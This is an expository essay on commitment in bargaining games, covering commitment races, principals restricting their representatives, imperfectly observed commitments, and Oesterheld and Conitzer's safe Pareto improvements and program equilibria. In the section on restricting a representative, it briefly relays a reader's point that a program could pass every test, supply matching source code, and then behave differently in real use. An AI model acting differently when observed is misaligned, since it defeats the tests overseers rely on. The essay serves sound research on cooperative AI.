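A closed-minded agent may also discover a rule that makes its planned action impossible, and its plan doesn't include an alternative.

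In Feinberg's game, the open-minded rule lets Alice keep the benefit of being unaware of a3 even after someone tells her about it, provided Bob can rely on her to follow the rule. Suppose Bob can predict Alice perfectly, and she commits to a1 before she has thought of a3. When she discovers a3, she asks which single action she should have committed to. Bob would have answered a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3, giving her 3, 2 and 0 respectively. So she stays with a1, although switching to a3 would now get her 4.

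### Objections to open-minded commitment

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader, Dagon, argues that an agent gives up value if it can revoke its commitments. If Ida moves first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring. Being able to back out can only hurt her, because it gives her opponent a reason to commit too. The reply is that Ida loses no expected value under the probabilities she now thinks she should have started with. An agent that defers to a better-informed version of itself will sometimes lose to an exploiter but will also avoid some crashes.

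Dagon also suggests that Ida could allow for her own ignorance from the start by giving some probability to her model being wrong. The authors agree that she should include a catchall like this, and that it could prevent some bad commitments. But she would still have to decide what to do when she thought of the crazy type in particular. Many philosophers believe that standard Bayesian theory can't handle growing awareness because it would need catchall propositions, which they consider defective. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this objection fails and that the standard theory is well suited to the task.

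Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, thinks the race would start again in another form. If agents revise their starting probabilities whenever they become aware of something new, another agent can influence them by doing something they had never thought of. That agent could commit to a "crazy" strategy, knowing that the others will then take it into account and give in.

The authors reply that the outcome is no worse than if the agents had been aware of everything from the start. That is true in the example. If Ida had known about the crazy type and thought its probability was above 1/10, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal Max would have dared. Open-mindedness removes only the advantage that not having thought of crazy drivers gave her against a normal Max, and the same ignorance would have made her crash into a crazy one. But others could still race to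 make her aware of threats, and Kokotajlo asks why this should be less objectionable than ordinary exploitation. He does think it plausible that an agent's starting probabilities are harder to influence than its current beliefs, since an act the agent has already considered wouldn't change those starting probabilities.

He also doubts that an agent can work out what it would have believed without any of its evidence, because evidence and pure reasoning may be hard to separate. The authors accept that this is a problem when the new possibility is logical or mathematical, but say it affects every decision theory that needs starting probabilities for such statements.

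Even in the simple driving example, Ida has no agreed way to choose the probability of the new possibility, and she needs to know whether it is above or below 1/10. Macé and colleagues discuss a popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same when a new one appears. It doesn't directly determine the new one's probability. Critics add that a new possibility can also be a reason to change those relative probabilities.

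An open-minded agent may also have strategic reasons to become closed-minded. Others may find it easier to simulate an agent with a fixed plan, which would make its commitments more effective. The agent would have to weigh this advantage against the risk of discovering later that its plan was bad.

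## Restricting a representative: credibility and harm to the principal

Nora's nephew Sam may get more for her van than she could because he isn't free to haggle. On the forum LessWrong, a user called gwillen describes the same effect in a pizza shop. A customer wants a pepperoni slice, but the shop has only the more expensive meat-lover's. If the shop is a family business, he can offer the owner the pepperoni price for it, and she will probably agree, since a discounted sale is better than none. At a chain, the person behind the counter can't change prices. The customer knows this, so he pays the full price.

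A representative's pay can have the same effect as his orders. If Nora promises Sam $200 for a sale at $9,000 or more, and nothing for a sale below that, he has no reason of his own to accept $7,000.

### Why not just resolve to refuse?

One reader of gwillen's post objected that nobody should become more powerful by having fewer choices. The reader argued that an owner who gains from lacking an option could keep it and resolve not to use it, and asked why a customer would react differently to a clerk who can't haggle than to an owner who won't.

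Suppose Nora sells the van herself and resolves never to go below $9,000. The florist offers $7,000 and starts to walk away. Nora would get $1,000 more by accepting than by selling to the dealer. The florist knows this and can't see Nora's resolution, so she has little reason to believe in it.

Another reader replied that customers easily believe a cashier won't exceed his authority, because the only person who could make an exception, the owner, isn't in the shop. They find it much harder to believe that an owner will turn down a profitable sale, even if she swears she will.

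The objection is stronger for agents that are transparent to each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, builds on earlier work about computer agents of this kind that can make conditional commitments. Such agents would see each other's resolutions as clearly as their rules, so a principal might gain nothing by sending a representative. But transparency is hard to achieve. As a reader of gwillen's post pointed out, a program could pass every test and provide matching source code when asked, then behave differently in real use.

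A customer could also adopt a policy of refusing to give in to rules that a company made to pressure him. If enough customers did this, the company would have no reason to make such rules. Some readers thought limited authority works partly because customers can't tell which rules a company needs to manage its staff and which it wrote to avoid haggling. gwillen suggests that a sign reading "all prices are final" would annoy people more than a clerk who can't change them.

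### Secret instructions

Suppose the florist makes a single offer, either $7,000 or $9,000, and Sam accepts or refuses. If Sam does what is best for Nora, he accepts either offer, so the florist offers $7,000. Now suppose Nora and Sam sign a contract that requires Sam to pay Nora a large penalty if he accepts $7,000. If the florist can read the contract and nobody can change it, she offers $9,000.

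Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether such a contract still works if the other side can't see it. He argued that it doesn't if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of getting the representative to do his job, and if the principal and representative have the same preferences over income and effort. In that case, delegation doesn't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes.

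Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. A contract that a principal writes only to motivate a representative, or to share risk with him, may then commit the representative as a side effect. For example, a firm might have to pay its salesman a bonus for high prices to get him to work hard. Buyers who know this can guess, without seeing his contract, that he will hold out for a high price.

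Even when Katz's conditions hold, a secret contract can matter in games where one side moves first. Without a contract, the van game has a Nash equilibrium in which the florist offers $9,000 because she expects a refusal at $7,000, but it depends on a threat Nora wouldn't want to carry out. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, describe earlier results by Koçkesen and Ok showing that a secret contract can make such a threat credible. If the florist believes there is a contract, she offers $9,000. Sam accepts and never has to pay the penalty, so Nora has no reason to regret signing.

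But if the florist believes there is no contract, she offers $7,000, and a contract would only make Nora lose the sale. So a secret restriction can sustain an expectation the florist already has, but Nora can't use it to create one.

### Instructions that can change

A contract also loses its force if the people who signed it can easily cancel it. Once the florist has offered $7,000, both Nora and Sam can gain by cancelling the contract and sharing the $1,000. The florist foresees this, so he or she offers $7,000. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that third-party contracts have no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate without friction.

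They study the friction that arises when one party to the contract can't see what the counterpart did. In a version of their bargaining example adapted to the van, Nora sells it herself but has promised a friend $1,100 if she sells to the florist and nothing if she doesn't, and the florist knows this. Selling to the florist at $7,000 would leave Nora $100 worse off than going to the dealer, so she would refuse. Selling at $9,000 would still leave her $1,900 better off.

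After an offer of $7,000, Nora could ask her friend to take $500 instead, and each of them would be $500 better off than with no sale. But the friend can't see the offer, and Nora would want the same reduction if the offer were $9,000. If he suspects that it is $9,000, he refuses, so the florist has to offer $9,000 to get the van. If he could check the offer, he would agree to the reduction when the offer was low, and the florist would go back to offering $7,000.

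This doesn't work in every game. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's other example, two people who prefer different outcomes choose in turn, and a contract of this kind has no effect.

### Commitments seen with error

The florist may also hear about a restriction through an unreliable channel. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with the payoffs below. The action names are added here, and the leader's payoff comes first.

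| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they move at the same time, the leader holds back, because that is better for him whatever the follower does. The follower competes, and each gets 4. If the leader can visibly commit to expanding, the follower yields and the leader gets 5.

Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that he expands, she will treat a report that he held back as a mistake and yield anyway. But then he would rather hold back and get 6, so he can't expand every time in equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the original one, with 4 each.

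van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomizing. With the payoffs above, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that he held back is then as likely to be true as false, since he holds back as often as the report is wrong. The follower always yields if the report says he expanded, and she yields about 49% of the time if it says he held back. This is just enough competition to stop him from holding back more often. He averages 4.99, so the error costs him almost nothing. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. At 75%, the leader still averages 4.5.

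The original equilibrium also remains, so the dispute is partly about which equilibrium people would play. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of equilibrium selection, and their combined theory selects the equilibrium with near-certain commitment. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, modelled players who learn or evolve over time. Most of their models allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage, and many select it.

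In Huck and Müller (1998), *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, students played a similar game for money over five rounds, with a new partner each time. When reports were 99% accurate, 19 of 20 leaders committed in the last round. At 90% accuracy, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 of 20 in the last. Followers mostly treated the report as true, and leaders learned that they did. This is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players in a very simple game, but a principal who bargains only once may be more like a first-round leader.

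A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as errors in observing it. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if she couldn't observe it. If she is sure what the leader will do, she has no reason to pay to observe it, and if she doesn't observe it, the leader has no reason to commit. The advantage of commitment returns if players are boundedly rational.

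Nora is in a better position than the leader in Bagwell's example, who would like to hold back once he is sure the follower will yield. In the original van game, the $9,000 equilibrium survives however unreliable the florist's information is. The $7,000 equilibrium also survives, because a florist who is sure Nora will ask for $7,000 can dismiss a report of a floor as a mistake. A perfectly visible floor would have settled which equilibrium is played, but errors in the florist's information leave both possible.

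### Ways a restriction can hurt the principal

Even a fully credible restriction can leave Nora worse off on average than the default, in which Sam does his best for her. The florist's limit might be either $10,000 or $8,500, and Nora doesn't know which. Without a restriction, Sam splits the difference between the dealer's $6,000 and the florist's limit, so he sells for $8,000 or $7,250. With a locked floor of $9,000, he sells to the florist for $9,000 or not at all. If the two limits are equally likely, Nora's average gain over the dealer's price is $1,625 without the floor and $1,500 with it.

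If the higher limit is 60% likely, the floor raises her average gain from $1,700 to $1,800. But there is a 40% chance that it will lose her a sale that would have gained her $1,250. Someone who sells a van every week might reasonably care only about the average, but a parliament that gives orders to its army might also care about the harm from a single failure.

The florist may also forbid her own buyer to go above $7,000, in which case the two representatives deadlock, like Schelling's buyer and seller who commit by letter. Nora can't easily estimate the chance of this, because it depends on a decision the florist makes while guessing about Nora. Some deadlocks end eventually, and Dutta's model has equilibria in which the players agree only after a delay.

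A restriction can also remove an option that turns out to be needed. Suppose the dealer goes out of business while Nora is on a long flight, and nobody else wants the van. That morning, selling to the florist for $7,000 would have gained her only $1,000 over the dealer's offer. Now it would gain her the full $7,000, but Sam can't accept. Nora could have let him call her in an emergency, but then the florist could ask him to call whenever he refused an offer, which would make the floor less credible.

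Finally, the counterpart may resent the restriction enough to retaliate. In Huck and Müller's experiment, when followers could see the leader's move perfectly, they responded to a commitment by competing in 10.4% of cases. This cost them 1.60 German marks each time and cost the leader 3.20. Leaders who committed still earned about 4.47 marks on average, compared with 3.20 if the leader held back and the follower competed. Committing would have earned less than 3.20 only if more than half of followers had retaliated. These players were anonymous and never met again, whereas a florist who deals with Nora regularly could also retaliate in later deals.

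### When the representative knows more than the principal

Nora is aware of more options than Sam, and she might want to use that advantage when she hires him. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013) studies contracts between a principal who knows every relevant action and a representative who doesn't. A naive representative takes the contract at face value, while a more sophisticated one asks why the principal would offer it. If he can't make sense of the offer, he may suspect a trap and reject it. The principal can exploit him more if such traps are rare, because he is then more likely to think a strange offer is a mistake.

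In many organizations, the representative knows of more options than the principal. Auster and Pavoni (2023), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, give the example of a procurement manager who knows the market better than the company he buys for. He can first tell the company about products it hasn't heard of. The company then lists the products he may buy, and after that he learns what the current job needs. The company can't use payments to change his incentives.

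Suppose the product grade a job needs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The manager wants that grade, and the company wants one 10 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from the grade it wants. If the company knows every product, its best rule is to let the manager buy anything up to grade 80. The cap matters only when the job needs a grade above 80. The needed grade then averages 90, so the grade the company wants averages 80.

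If the company hasn't heard of the products around grade 80, the manager does best by hiding those between roughly 72 and 88 and revealing the rest. The company would like to set the cap at 80, but the nearest products it knows about, at roughly 72 and 88, are equally far from 80. Allowing grade 88 is therefore no worse for it than stopping at 72, and Auster and Pavoni assume that it breaks ties in the manager's favor. The manager could also avoid the tie by revealing a product slightly below 88.

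The manager gives up some flexibility when the need is between 72 and 80, but when the need is above 80 he can buy grade 88 instead of 80. His average loss falls by about two-thirds compared with full awareness, while the company's average loss rises by about 10%.

Auster and Pavoni prove that, when a simple cap would be best for a fully aware company, the manager hides something if and only if the company doesn't know the product at the cap. If the cap is grade 80 and the company knows that grade, he reveals everything. If it knows grade 85 but nothing closer to 80, he can hide only the products between 75 and 85. He hides more when they disagree more. If the company wanted a grade 20 below the need instead of 10, the cap would be 60 and he would hide the products between about 43 and 77.

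The result also depends on the company being unaware of the products, not just uncertain whether they are available. If it knew that grade 80 might be on the market, it could add "grade 80, if available" to the list of permitted products. A list of forbidden products would protect the company even less, because the manager could buy anything it hadn't thought to forbid and so would reveal nothing.

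The company could instead let the manager propose additions to the list once he knows what the job needs. For a given list, this helps both sides because he can fill the gap with products that suit the job. But it also gives him a reason to hide more products at the start, since he can reveal them later when that benefits him. In this example, the company gains from allowing additions only if it already knows a product within about 12 grades of the cap.

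Auster and Pavoni also point out that the same model describes a representative who decides which actions to make possible, rather than which ones to mention. He then gains by removing moderate options, much as Schelling's negotiators do, but he restricts his own principal. Some evidence from their earlier survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors fits the model. Less knowledgeable investors reported that their advisers had offered them fewer products, and they saw those products as more extreme.

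Whether a representative tells the principal about a possibility she has overlooked depends on what it is. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) consider a buyer who hasn't thought of some of the costs a supplier might have. If she has overlooked only high costs, suppliers with those costs tell her, because otherwise she wouldn't offer them a contract they could accept. When there are three possible costs, suppliers with the two lower costs also want to tell her about the highest, since they look better by comparison. This isn't always true when there are more than three. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her. Knowing about them would make every supplier look worse, and the low-cost suppliers earn more under the contract she offers while unaware of them.

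### What a harmless restriction would have to guarantee

A useful restriction that can't hurt Nora must do at least as well as the default in every case, not just on average, whatever the florist's limit is and whatever she has told her own buyer. If an option might become necessary, Sam must be able to restore it when circumstances change, but not just because the florist asks. Nora also has to know what the options are, and if she relies on Sam for the list, he may have left some out.

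The florist should also do at least as well as she would under the default, or she may retaliate or impose a restriction of her own. This rules out a floor that only moves money from her to Nora. The gain has to come from avoiding outcomes that are bad for both, such as failed sales.

Nora can't check any of this by comparing results, because once she restricts Sam, she never finds out what he would have done otherwise. She can't reliably predict it either, because of the equilibrium selection problem. So the guarantee has to hold however the representatives would have played, as in a safe Pareto improvement.

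## Safe Pareto improvements: restrictions that leave no principal worse off

Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way to restrict representatives safely without predicting how they will play. The principals give their representatives a smaller game with the same strategic structure as the original. The representatives should then play it the same way, but a clash between them harms the principals far less. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work on "surrogate goals".

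### The Demand Game

Aliceland and Bobbesia each have two things to decide about the desert: whether to demand it, and whether to raise an army or send only their leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer use these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Army demands | Army refrains | Leader demands | Leader refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
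| Leader demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so both options with an army strictly dominate both without one. By default, the two commissions therefore reach only the four outcomes in the top left corner, which form a game much like Chicken. In one equilibrium Aliceland gets the desert, and in another Bobbesia does. In a third, each side demands the desert with probability 1/4, so they go to war with probability 1/16 and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

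Both parliaments could order their armies to refrain, which would give each country a payoff of 1. But a parliament that expects its own commission to win the desert would refuse, because it expects a payoff of 2. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* adds that players may hide their expectations for strategic reasons, so the parliaments may never agree on what the default is worth.

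Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution has two parts. Both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, which leaves only the two options with a leader. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were war. The commissions then play this game:

| | Leader demands | Leader refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Leader demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Leader refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

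These numbers match those in the top left corner of the first table. If the commissions play both games the same way, every result they would have reached with armies has a counterpart without armies. The next table compares what the countries actually get.

| What would have happened by default | Real payoffs | What happens instead | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both armies demand | −3, −3 | Both leaders demand | 1, 1 |
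| Only Aliceland's army demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland's leader demands | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's army demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia's leader demands | 0, 2 |
| Both armies refrain | 1, 1 | Both leaders refrain | 1, 1 |

A harmless quarrel between leaders replaces war, and nothing else changes. If the chance of war was q, each country gains 4q on average. In the third equilibrium, for example, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know q, or who would have won the desert, to see that neither country can end up worse off.

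### Why the payoffs have to change

Suppose the parliaments ban armies but let the commissions use the countries' real payoffs. A clash between leaders is then worth 1 to each side:

| | Leader demands | Leader refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Leader demands | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Leader refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Demanding is now the better choice whatever the other side does, so both leaders demand and each country gets 1. This leaves a country better off if it would otherwise have gone to war or given up the desert. But if Aliceland's commission would have won the desert without disarmament, disarmament leaves Aliceland worse off by 1. A parliament that thinks this is likely has a reason to refuse.

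One side gave way because it feared war. If the commissions have nothing to fear, they bargain differently, and a country may end up worse off. Scoring the clash at −3 keeps the commissions afraid of it while sparing the countries the war.

Changing the score without banning armies would achieve nothing, because raising an army would still strictly dominate sending a leader and the commissions would play the original game.

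The clash's score also has to match the actual payoff of war. In the conference version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer set both at −5. If the parliaments scored the clash at −3 while war was still worth −5, each commission would demand a quarter of the time, instead of the default sixth, in the equilibrium where both randomize.

### The formal definition

Let G be the original game and u(a) the list of the principals' payoffs from an outcome a. A subset game G′ gives each representative some or all of the actions in G, and it may give the representatives different payoffs. Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives would reach in G, and Π(G′) for the one they would reach in G′. Oesterheld and Conitzer call G′ a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if

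u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every principal. The SPI is strict if, in addition, somebody has a positive chance of doing better. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' real payoffs u. The altered payoffs affect only what the representatives do.

The words "with certainty" rule out restrictions like Nora's locked floor, which could raise her average profit but would sometimes lose her a sale. The principals may have several theories of how their representatives think and no idea how likely each one is, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. An SPI does at least as well as the default under all of the theories, so the principals don't have to choose between them.

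The restriction guarantees only that each principal does at least as well as it would have by default. Bobbesia may still get 0 in the restricted game, but only if it would have got 0 anyway. This guarantee also depends on assumptions about how representatives play. Without such assumptions, the commissions could be reckless in one game and timid in the other.

### Two assumptions about representatives

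**Dominance.** Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action doesn't change what they do. In the Demand Game, the commissions therefore play as if the options without an army didn't exist. The deletion can be repeated, since removing one action may make another strictly dominated.

This doesn't extend to weakly dominated actions, which never do better than some other action and sometimes do worse. The following standard kind of example shows why.

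| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, and the row player ends up with 2. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and the row player ends up with 1. The two deletions can't both leave play unchanged, because the row player would then have to get both 1 and 2. With strict dominance, the order of deletion never matters.

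**Isomorphism.** Two games are isomorphic if we can match up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one are a rescaled version of her payoffs in the other. In symbols, if Φ matches each outcome a of the first game with an outcome of the second, then for every player i and every outcome a,

uᵢ(a) = λᵢ u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ,

where λᵢ is a positive number and cᵢ is any number. Changing λ and c is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play isomorphic games in matching ways, provided neither game has any strictly dominated actions left.

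Rescaling makes it easier to write a contract. A parliament can't easily pay its commission −3, but it could pay $30,000 plus $10,000 for each point. The commission would then get nothing after a clash, and $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000 after the other results. Rescaling doesn't change the game if the commissions care only about their average pay.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions don't contradict each other by imagining representatives who play from a book. Each page describes one game without strictly dominated actions and recommends a move, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. To play any game, a representative deletes the strictly dominated actions, finds the page with an isomorphic game and translates the recommended move back to the game being played. Representatives who play this way satisfy both assumptions.

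The two commissions may give incompatible advice in their books. If both recommend demanding, then without the restriction the countries go to war, but in the restricted game their leaders' clash does no harm. The parliaments therefore gain from the restriction without having to read either book.

The improvement can hold "with certainty" even when representatives randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that any dice were rolled when the books were printed, so the same roll decides both games. If the commissions rolled fresh dice for each game, Bobbesia might win the desert in one and lose it in the other. The parliaments could then say only that every result is as likely as its counterpart, which still leaves both at least as well off on average.

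### When the assumptions may fail

The dominance assumption is plausible when representatives choose once, at the same time, and can't commit themselves further, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it becomes implausible if the game is repeated or the representatives can make binding promises. For example, if the two commissions could sign a treaty not to raise armies, they might send only their leaders by default, even though sending the army strictly dominates this in the table. The parliaments would then have been wrong about the default outcome they were trying to improve on.

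Even when the assumption holds, it can be too weak to establish an SPI. Suppose Aliceland has a second plan for sending the army to demand the desert, which gives the same results as the first against an army and slightly different results against a leader. Neither plan strictly dominates the other, so Aliceland has three actions left but only two unarmed actions to match them with. The two assumptions then no longer yield the SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer recover it by also assuming that representatives treat duplicate actions as interchangeable.

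The isomorphism assumption is more open to doubt because it implies that names don't matter. Suppose Aliceland has a famous army and Bobbesia has a famous negotiator. In the game with armies, both commissions might expect Aliceland to demand and Bobbesia to refrain. In the game with leaders, they might expect the reverse. Aliceland would then get 0 in the restricted game instead of the 2 it would have got by default.

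Schelling's focal points, the customs and precedents that draw people to one equilibrium, are a good reason to take this objection seriously. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context matters, it should be part of the description of the game. Either the assumption doesn't apply to such games, or the principals have to carry the context over along with the actions. This reply preserves the assumption but limits where it can be used, because the parliaments would have to know which details matter to their commissions.

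Two games can match each other in more than one way. For example, relabelling Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock leaves Rock-Paper-Scissors unchanged. If every matching had to describe what the representatives do, one who chose Rock would also have to choose Paper. So Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that at least one matching does. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) restates the assumption to allow any result that one of the matchings would give. The principals needn't know which matching is right, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one matching leaves nobody worse off, they all do.

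### Representatives who know the stakes are unreal

Aliceland's commission knows that a clash between leaders won't kill anyone. If it still wants what is best for its country, it will assign the clash its real payoff of 1 and always demand. If both commissions reason this way, each country gets 1, just as if the parliaments had banned armies without changing the payoffs.

Bobbesia does worse if only Aliceland's commission reasons this way. Aliceland's leader always demands, and Bobbesia's commission still treats a clash as war, so it refrains. Bobbesia gets 0, although it might have got 1 or 2 by default. Aliceland's commission doesn't have to ignore the new stakes, as long as Bobbesia's commission believes that it ignores them.

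A commission may also take the stakes partly seriously. Suppose both commissions give weight w to their country's real result and 1 − w to the score they were told to use. The clash is then worth −3 + 4w to each. When w is a quarter, the clash is worth −2, and in the equilibrium where both randomize, each demands a third of the time instead of a quarter. When w is above three-quarters, each always demands. With any w above zero, the games no longer match exactly, so the principals lose their guarantee.

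The contract described above deals with this if the commission members care only about their pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine software representatives whose goals come from smart contracts, which are publicly verifiable programs on a blockchain. In both cases, the representative must follow the instruction rather than the principal's real interests. But the parliaments chose their commissions partly because they trusted them to care about the country, which makes the commissions better suited to the default than to the SPI.

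### Outcome correspondence

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the term outcome correspondence for a statement about how the results of two games, G and G′, are related. Let Φ assign to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of G′. They write G ~Φ G′ if the result of G′ is certain to be in the set that Φ assigns to the result of G. When this holds, the representatives are certain not to reach any outcome of G to which Φ assigns the empty set.

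The argument for the Demand Game consists of two such statements:

1. By the dominance assumption, the full game corresponds to the game with only the army options. Each of the four outcomes with two armies corresponds to itself, and the other 12 correspond to nothing.
2. By the isomorphism assumption, the game with only the army options corresponds to the restricted game, with each army's move matched to the same move by a leader.

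We can chain correspondences, so the full game also corresponds to the restricted one. We can reverse them too. Any two games correspond trivially if we pair each outcome of one with every outcome of the other.

The trivial correspondence is sometimes enough to show that a restriction is a safe Pareto improvement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. By the dominance assumption, their representatives defect by default. If the players allow their representatives only to cooperate, each player gets 3. This works without changing any payoffs or assuming anything about isomorphic games, because the representatives don't have to choose between equilibria in either game.

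Oesterheld and Conitzer's central theorem is that G′ is an SPI on G if and only if some correspondence between them never maps an outcome of G to an outcome of G′ that is worse for any principal. If every possible result of G′ is at least as good for every principal as the corresponding result of G, the principals can't lose. Conversely, if G′ is an SPI on G, we can let Φ assign to each outcome of G every outcome of G′ that is at least as good for everyone, and this correspondence must hold.

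That second half follows almost directly from the definition, so the theorem doesn't provide new SPIs by itself. But it implies that any argument for a restriction's safety must rest on some claim about how play in the two games is related, and the principals can examine that claim directly.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same method to someone who decides which game other people will play. Suppose you can have Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better for them may depend on how they would play Chicken. But if you can show that one game's result is always better than another's, you can choose it without knowing how they would play. The chooser may also rank outcomes differently, for example by how good they are for one favoured player. The better game is then a "safe improvement" that need not be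 a Pareto improvement.

### How hard it is to find one

Searching for an SPI using only the two assumptions takes two steps. The first is to delete strictly dominated actions until none are left, which a computer can do quickly. The second is to match the surviving actions with actions of the original game so that no outcome maps to one that is worse for any principal.

In the Demand Game, each country has two surviving actions and four actions to match them with. This gives 12 possible matchings for each country and 144 combinations for both. Only two of the 144 combinations leave neither country worse off. One matches every action with itself, and the other is the SPI.

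This number grows very quickly. If each player has 30 actions and 15 survive, there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to match them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an SPI of this kind exists is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed matching is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly in large games. Their proof shows that such a method would also solve subgraph isomorphism, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether one network contains a copy of another. They write the two networks as payoff tables, so that finding the SPI amounts to finding the copy.

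This result is about the hardest cases. If only a few actions remain after deletion, a computer can try every matching. The problem is also much easier in token games, where the representatives choose symbolic moves and the principals decide beforehand which real outcome each result stands for.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* considers a different computational problem, in which the input is a list of games and arbitrary assumptions about how the games correspond. Deciding whether these assumptions make one game a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample, which is a way of playing all the games that fits the assumptions but makes the supposed improvement worse. Showing that no counterexample exists can be very hard.

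### Making the restriction conditional

Aliceland would be foolish to disarm on its own. If it limits its commission to sending a leader whatever Bobbesia does, Bobbesia can send an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. So each parliament makes its restriction depend on the other's. Both give this instruction:

*If the other country's instruction is identical to this one, play the restricted game. Otherwise, send the army to demand the desert.*

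The commissions must be able to read each other's instructions and be bound to follow their own. Researchers study arrangements like this as program games, in which each player writes a computer program that takes the other players' programs as input and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a classic example by Preston McAfee in which each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other program has the same code and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by changing programs, because the other would then defect. Oesterheld and Conitzer add one command to the programming language, which tells a capable representative to play a given game as well as it can. The principal who writes the program doesn't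 need to know how the representative will play.

If Bobbesia changes its instruction in any way, it faces an army that is certain to demand the desert, and the best it can do is refrain and get 0. If it keeps the agreed instruction, it gets 0, 1 or 2, so it can't gain by changing. The same is true of Aliceland.

A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. In the Demand Game it is 0 for both countries. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that any SPI can be played in a program equilibrium if the default gives every principal at least her threat point on average. A principal can't gain by changing her program, because she would then get at most her threat point. The default gives her at least that much on average, and the SPI gives her at least as much on average as the default.

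The condition would fail if, for example, the commissions went to war half the time and refrained the other half, giving each country an average of −1. A parliament that expected this should order the army to refrain rather than let its commission decide, since refraining never gives it less than 0. So the condition mostly excludes cases in which a principal shouldn't have delegated at all. The proof also works if only the SPI gives everyone her threat point. In the Demand Game it always does, so the instructions are in equilibrium however warlike the commissions are.

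The threat in the second sentence of the instruction is necessary. If that sentence were instead "Otherwise, do whatever is best for us," Bobbesia could order its army to demand the desert no matter what. Aliceland's commission would read this order and refrain, and Bobbesia would get 2.

But the threat makes small mistakes dangerous. If the two parliaments' instructions differ by even a comma, each commission treats the other country as a cheat and sends its army. Each country then gets −3, which may be much worse than the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention several alternatives to comparing texts, including programs that simulate each other or prove things about each other. The parliaments could also use a joint contract that takes effect only when both have signed it.

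The existence of an equilibrium among the principals also does not mean that they will choose it. The construction adapts a 2004 theorem by Moshe Tennenholtz, which shows that program games have equilibria for any payoffs the players could reach in the original game by choosing independently, provided no player gets less than her threat point. These include an equilibrium in which Aliceland simply gets the desert. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni therefore warns that parties are not guaranteed to adopt SPIs.

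### Changing programs instead of games

DiGiovanni and colleagues define SPIs more broadly, as ways of transforming the players' programs. A transformation is an SPI if it leaves no player worse off, whatever programs the players start with, and makes somebody better off in at least one case. They consider players who do have probabilities for what others will submit, and who choose the program that looks best given those probabilities.

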